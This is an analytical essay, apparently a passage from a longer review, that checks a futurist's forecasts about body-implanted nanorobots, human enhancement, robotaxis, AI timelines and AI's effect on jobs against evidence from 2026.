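Several developments would show well before 2080 whether the forecast is on course:

- Tissue or machines of this kind work inside patients for years, since few healthy people would accept frequent operations or injections.
- Doctors can adjust them, switch them off and remove them. Without that control they would not be programmable in any useful sense.
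- A patient receives one of the listed abilities as a treatment, such as stored oxygen for failing lungs or stronger muscles for a wasting disease.
- A regulator allows a trial whose only purpose is to improve healthy volunteers.

The last of these would be the strongest evidence for the forecast, because staying sober rarely justifies the risks that people reasonably take to survive heart failure. If none of the four has happened by about 2050, the forecast will look doubtful.

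Experiments in cells are much weaker evidence for the forecast. Tzezana's later articles on Hayadan cover tiny self-propelled robots made of human cells, and a Chinese proposal to protect human cells from radiation with genes from tardigrades, which are hardy microscopic animals. Both loosely fit the forecast, but neither gives a person a new ability.

### Is there really "no doubt"?

Tzezana writes that the basis for these technologies already existed in laboratories in 2013. This was partly true for a few of them, since Bachelet's barrels and Dvir's tissue both worked in a dish. But no researcher in the chapter had used such a machine to store oxygen, break down alcohol, strengthen a muscle or control a gene. Tzezana also cites the general pace of progress, which is a reason to expect large changes in medicine but not these particular ones.

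Enhancement will arrive only if the machines work in people, last, remain under control, are safe enough for healthy people, and win the approval of regulators and buyers. Even if each of these five conditions is likely to be met, meeting all of them is less certain. As an illustration, if each independently had a 90 per cent chance of being met, the chance of meeting all five would be about 59 per cent.

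The best argument for Tzezana's forecast is the length of time he allows. The year 2100 was 87 years away when the book came out in 2013, and 87 years earlier, in 1926, doctors had no antibiotics or pacemakers. His list is also long, so some version of one item could succeed even if the others never do. The slow progress of Dvir's tissue is consistent with his forecast too. Going from sensors in a dish to recordings in a living rat took 13 years, so "many decades" is a sensible estimate for healthy people, and more realistic than the hundreds of years that one Hayadan reader thought possible. The evidence in the chapter could have supported calling enhancement before 2100 more likely than not, but not certain.

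## Computing, artificial intelligence and robots

No chapter of *The Guide to the Future* on computing, artificial intelligence (AI) or robots is openly available, so any forecasts it makes on those subjects cannot be judged. The chapter about machines inside the body does not mention AI, but it contains one remark about the robots of 2013 and another about computers. Tzezana has often written and spoken about both subjects since.

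### Robots and computers in the chapter

Tzezana begins the chapter by separating living things, which can move by themselves as even a snail does, from lifeless ones such as a hammer. He puts robots closer to the hammer, because the most sophisticated of them still looked like "a poor human imitation". This describes robots in 2013, so there is no forecast to assess. It also judges robots by their likeness to people, which is a poor guide to how useful they are. In early 2016, Tzezana himself addressed a committee of the Knesset, Israel's parliament, through a telepresence robot, a machine that carries a video link for someone who is far away. The robot did its job even though it was a very poor imitation of a human. According to Evyatar, in *The Knesset held a debate on the impact of robotics*, the members lined up for pictures with the "Tzezanabot".

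Bachelet told Tzezana that people can control almost everything around them by computer except the molecules inside the body, and that he wanted to "automate every molecule in the human body". He had studied termites and the social behaviour of insects before he turned to DNA, and Tzezana describes the nanorobots as acting like termites, which build complicated nests by following simple rules, without a supervisor. The barrel-shaped nanorobots in the cockroaches worked together in a similar way, but their rules had only two inputs, while a human cell contains thousands of kinds of protein. Bachelet gave no date, and he can hardly have meant "every molecule" literally, so his hope is too vague to judge.

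### Why driverless cars were late

The available text of the book does not discuss driverless cars. Tzezana gave his views on them in Hayadan's *Why the autonomous cars failed*, which Hayadan dates to 31 January 2023, so those views can't be used to judge the book's forecasts.

By Tzezana's figures, investors had put 106 billion dollars into driverless vehicles since 2010. Driverless taxis had reached some cities but were far from replacing taxi drivers, and privately owned driverless cars had barely arrived. He recalls that Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, said in 2014 that a Tesla would probably be able to do 90 per cent of its own driving the following year, and made similar promises every year afterwards.

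Tzezana gives three reasons for the delay. The main one is that the cars learn from examples and cope badly with anything the examples left out. In 2022, a Tesla driving itself to its owner ran into a parked private plane. Tzezana also imagines a car that has learned to brake for a long-haired boy in a blue shirt chasing a ball, but fails to brake for a bald boy or one in a red shirt. The plane is the better example, because a car confused by every new shirt could not drive through a city at all, and training on many different pedestrians teaches it to ignore such details. The main difficulty is rare events, which a single car seldom meets but a large fleet meets every day. Tesla's customers had driven more than five billion kilometres to train its software, and Tzezana concludes that even this was too little.

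He also blames the official response to an accident in March 2018 (he dates it to late 2019), when one of Uber's test cars killed a woman crossing the road with a bicycle. The software kept switching its label for her between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and called for braking only 1.3 seconds before the car hit her. According to the police, the human supervisor was watching a television show on her phone. Tzezana believes that authorities worldwide then became stricter, which left the companies less time on the road to train their cars. He admits that clear evidence of this is hard to find, yet he has "no doubt" about it, the same words he used in the book about enhancement before 2100.

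His remaining reason is commercial. Most of the companies were developing a complete driverless car and had nothing to sell until it worked. The Israeli company Mobileye sold cameras and sensors that made ordinary cars safer, and at the end of 2022 it was worth almost 17 billion dollars on the stock market. Waymo's estimated value had fallen from 175 billion dollars to 30 billion in five years. Waymo's owner, Google's parent company Alphabet, could afford to keep funding it, so relying on a single product was most dangerous for companies without such an owner.

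### Robotaxis in 2026

Tzezana predicted that the driverless vehicles of the near future would be taxis, and that they would travel mainly in reserved lanes, probably fenced off from pedestrians. He credits Amnon Shashua, the head of Mobileye, with the underlying idea that cars that handle unexpected events badly should drive where fewer of them occur.

Tzezana's forecast about robotaxis partly came true. They now operate in San Francisco, but on ordinary streets rather than in the separate lanes he expected. In Chelsea News' *Robotaxis Are Ready; New York City Isn’t*, a student describes coming home to San Francisco for Thanksgiving and finding that their 14-year-old sister now casually took robotaxis alone after midnight. According to The Autopian's *Robotaxis Create No Net Positive*, Jeffrey Tumlin, who used to run the city's transport system, found that robotaxis, particularly Waymo's,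 predict erratic human behaviour better than he had expected. Tzezana thought they lacked this ability, and having it explains why they could do without separate lanes.

In most of the world, however, robotaxis still pose little threat to taxi drivers. *Here at Last*, a Boston Consulting Group report, forecasts that they will remain concentrated in large, high-wage cities for at least a decade. At current rates, a company needs four to six years to cover a city's entire service area. The report forecasts between 700,000 and 3 million robotaxis worldwide by 2035. Even the higher figure would be only about one in 500 of the world's roughly 1.5 billion motor vehicles.

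The outlook is very different for drivers in the chosen cities, where BCG thinks robotaxis could take up to 85 per cent of taxi and ride-hailing trips. The *Robotaxi Open Letter*, from groups that represent drivers, cites early analysis showing that pay is already falling in cities with robotaxis. These groups have an interest in the matter, but the effect is plausible because more cars are competing for the same passengers. Tumlin sees greater convenience for passengers but no net benefit for San Francisco's transport as a whole.

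Private driverless cars remain the harder goal. Ofir (2026), in *Autonomous Vehicles Need to Serve More Than Just the People*, complains that the industry has mostly used its technology "to build a better taxi". He runs an Israeli driving-software company and wants more attention for public transport, so he has a reason to belittle taxis, but his description fits the order Tzezana expected.

Tzezana thought private driverless cars would certainly be possible once AI could learn any field that humans can and specialise in it at a human level. He wrote that he would be very surprised if AI reached that level before 2030, and he bet on 2040 or 2050. The forecast is not yet due, and expert opinion in 2026 is divided. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute (June 2026) asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every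 mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert answer, assuming this happens this century, was 2050, close to Tzezana's bet. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (November 2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030.

Autonomous cars may arrive before either date. Waymo's taxis already handle city traffic, although they can't learn law or medicine. The headline of Rhein's *By the end of the decade, autonomous cars will drive* gives a much earlier date than Tzezana's forecast, and progress since 2023 makes that date easier to believe.

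### From programmer to plumber

Tzezana's forecasts about work have changed more than those about cars. In 2016 he told Evyatar that low-skilled jobs that machines could take over would need "less and less workers" and offer worsening conditions. He was pessimistic about the short term but optimistic about the long term. By about the end of 2019 he sounded gloomier. Robitzki reports in *Futurist Predicts “The End of the World as We Know It”* that Tzezana argued the jobs that survive automation tend to pay less, so the middle class will vanish even if unemployment stays low.

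In 2026 he was more worried about highly skilled workers. He predicted in an interview with Weissberg (2026), *Thanks to AI, High-Tech Workers Will Realise They Have No Choice*, that many people in high-tech would realise they had no choice and take up blue-collar work. Shafir reported that at a Globes business conference on 1 December he again forecast a move to manual trades.

His own explanation of the trouble with driverless cars makes this more plausible. A programmer's work is text, AI has been trained on an enormous amount of text, and a computer can often check whether the result runs. A plumber works in a different bathroom every day, with old pipes in awkward places, and can't undo a mistake that floods the flat. But robotaxis have shown that machines can learn to handle messy surroundings. If robots for repair work follow, the trades will be safer for only some years, and a 30-year-old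 programmer who retrains might have to change careers again.

Employment figures support the first half of his forecast, that AI would reduce demand for office skills, but only for young workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (August 2026) that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most AI-exposed jobs was 19 per cent below that of their peers. The Banque de France reported in *Generative AI* (October 2026) that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, and found that youth hiring had fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, according to *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (Head Topics,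 November 2026).

These findings suggest that employers are hiring fewer beginners, which is different from experienced workers leaving. None of them shows programmers becoming plumbers. A graduate who never gets a first job in software may well learn a trade, but a 45-year-old with a mortgage and 20 years' experience will probably try for another office job first. Call-centre workers seem to behave this way. In *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026), Revelio Labs found that in the middle-income countries it studied, half of those who moved on went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. That fits what Tzezana said in 2019 better than what he said in 2026.

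News about high-tech jobs in Israel is mixed. Globes' *The Dollar, the Epidemic of Layoffs and the Effects of AI* (2026), a report on a June technology conference, mentions layoffs in its headline. In September, Ynet's *Where Is Israel's High-Tech Locomotive Heading?* (2026) listed a shortage of high-tech staff among the industry's most pressing problems. The two reports could both be right if companies are dismissing some kinds of worker and cannot find others.

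The trades have room for more workers. Ynet's *When a Licensed Contractor Competes with an Unlicensed One* (2026) reports that speakers at a conference of renovation contractors described a shortage of workers and difficulty recruiting Israelis. If programmers were already moving into this work in large numbers, contractors would have less trouble finding workers. The official in charge of registering contractors also said that competition from unlicensed rivals was unfair, and such competition might discourage newcomers from spending time and money on a licence.

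Demand for the trades is uncertain too. People and Computers' *High-Tech No Longer Provides a Safety Net* (2026) points out that other Israeli industries have depended on high-tech's growth and suffer when it slows. Programmers who lose well-paid jobs are likely to postpone kitchen renovations. High-tech layoffs could therefore leave more people looking for work as renovators and fewer customers to hire them.

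As reported, Tzezana's forecast is too vague to judge because it gives no date and no number for "many". It could be tested if he predicted, for example, what share of Israel's high-tech workers will be in manual trades by 2035.

Adi Yoffe, a trend analyst who appeared with Tzezana at the December conference, said instead that the full-time job should be cut into pieces. This is advice more than a forecast, so it cannot come true or fail in the same way. The employment studies are also of little use in assessing it, because they count people with jobs, not the hours they work or the number of employers they have. The French figures, for instance, would not change if everyone kept a job but worked four days a week. Average hours and the number of people with two or more part-time jobs would be better tests. Her answer and Tzezana's are compatible, since someone could write software for half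 the week and install boilers for the rest.

### Preferring a robot

In the July interview Tzezana also discussed the possibility that people will come to prefer robots to humans. Taxis are an early test of this. The writer in The Autopian says that women he knows have sent him their location during a ride because the driver seemed strange or was going the wrong way, and he thinks a driverless car greatly reduces this danger. Such passengers may choose a robot to avoid being alone with a stranger rather than because they especially like robots.

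Most people in Western countries have not reached even that point. According to BCG, 30 to 35 per cent of people in the United States and Europe are willing to use robotaxis, compared with about 60 per cent of Chinese consumers. Willingness is also much weaker than preference, since a passenger may accept a robotaxi because it is cheaper or arrives first. Even a preference for robotaxis would be little evidence about nursing or teaching, where human company is part of the service. This forecast is also too vague to judge, because it has no date or named occupation.

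### Worries about control

Hayadan reported that in October 2026 Tzezana, a co-founder of an AI safety institute, warned Israeli technology executives that autonomous AI agents, which carry out tasks with little human direction, are hard to control and need supervision and safety testing. His second book, *Rulers of the Future*, deals with a danger that comes from people. Van Creveld's review of it, *From Bad to Worse, I Myself Would Say*, describes how rulers have always gathered information about their subjects to hold on to power, and how networks of sensors, computers and AI could help them do so.

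Tzezana expresses neither worry in the available chapter of *The Guide to the Future*. He comes closest when he mentions that some people expect the cyborgs of science fiction, which he dismisses, to replace humanity. He quotes Bachelet's assurance that the nanorobots will "do the action we programmed them to do", but he should also have asked what would happen if the program contained a mistake or somebody else gained control of it, since these machines are supposed to switch a person's genes on and off.
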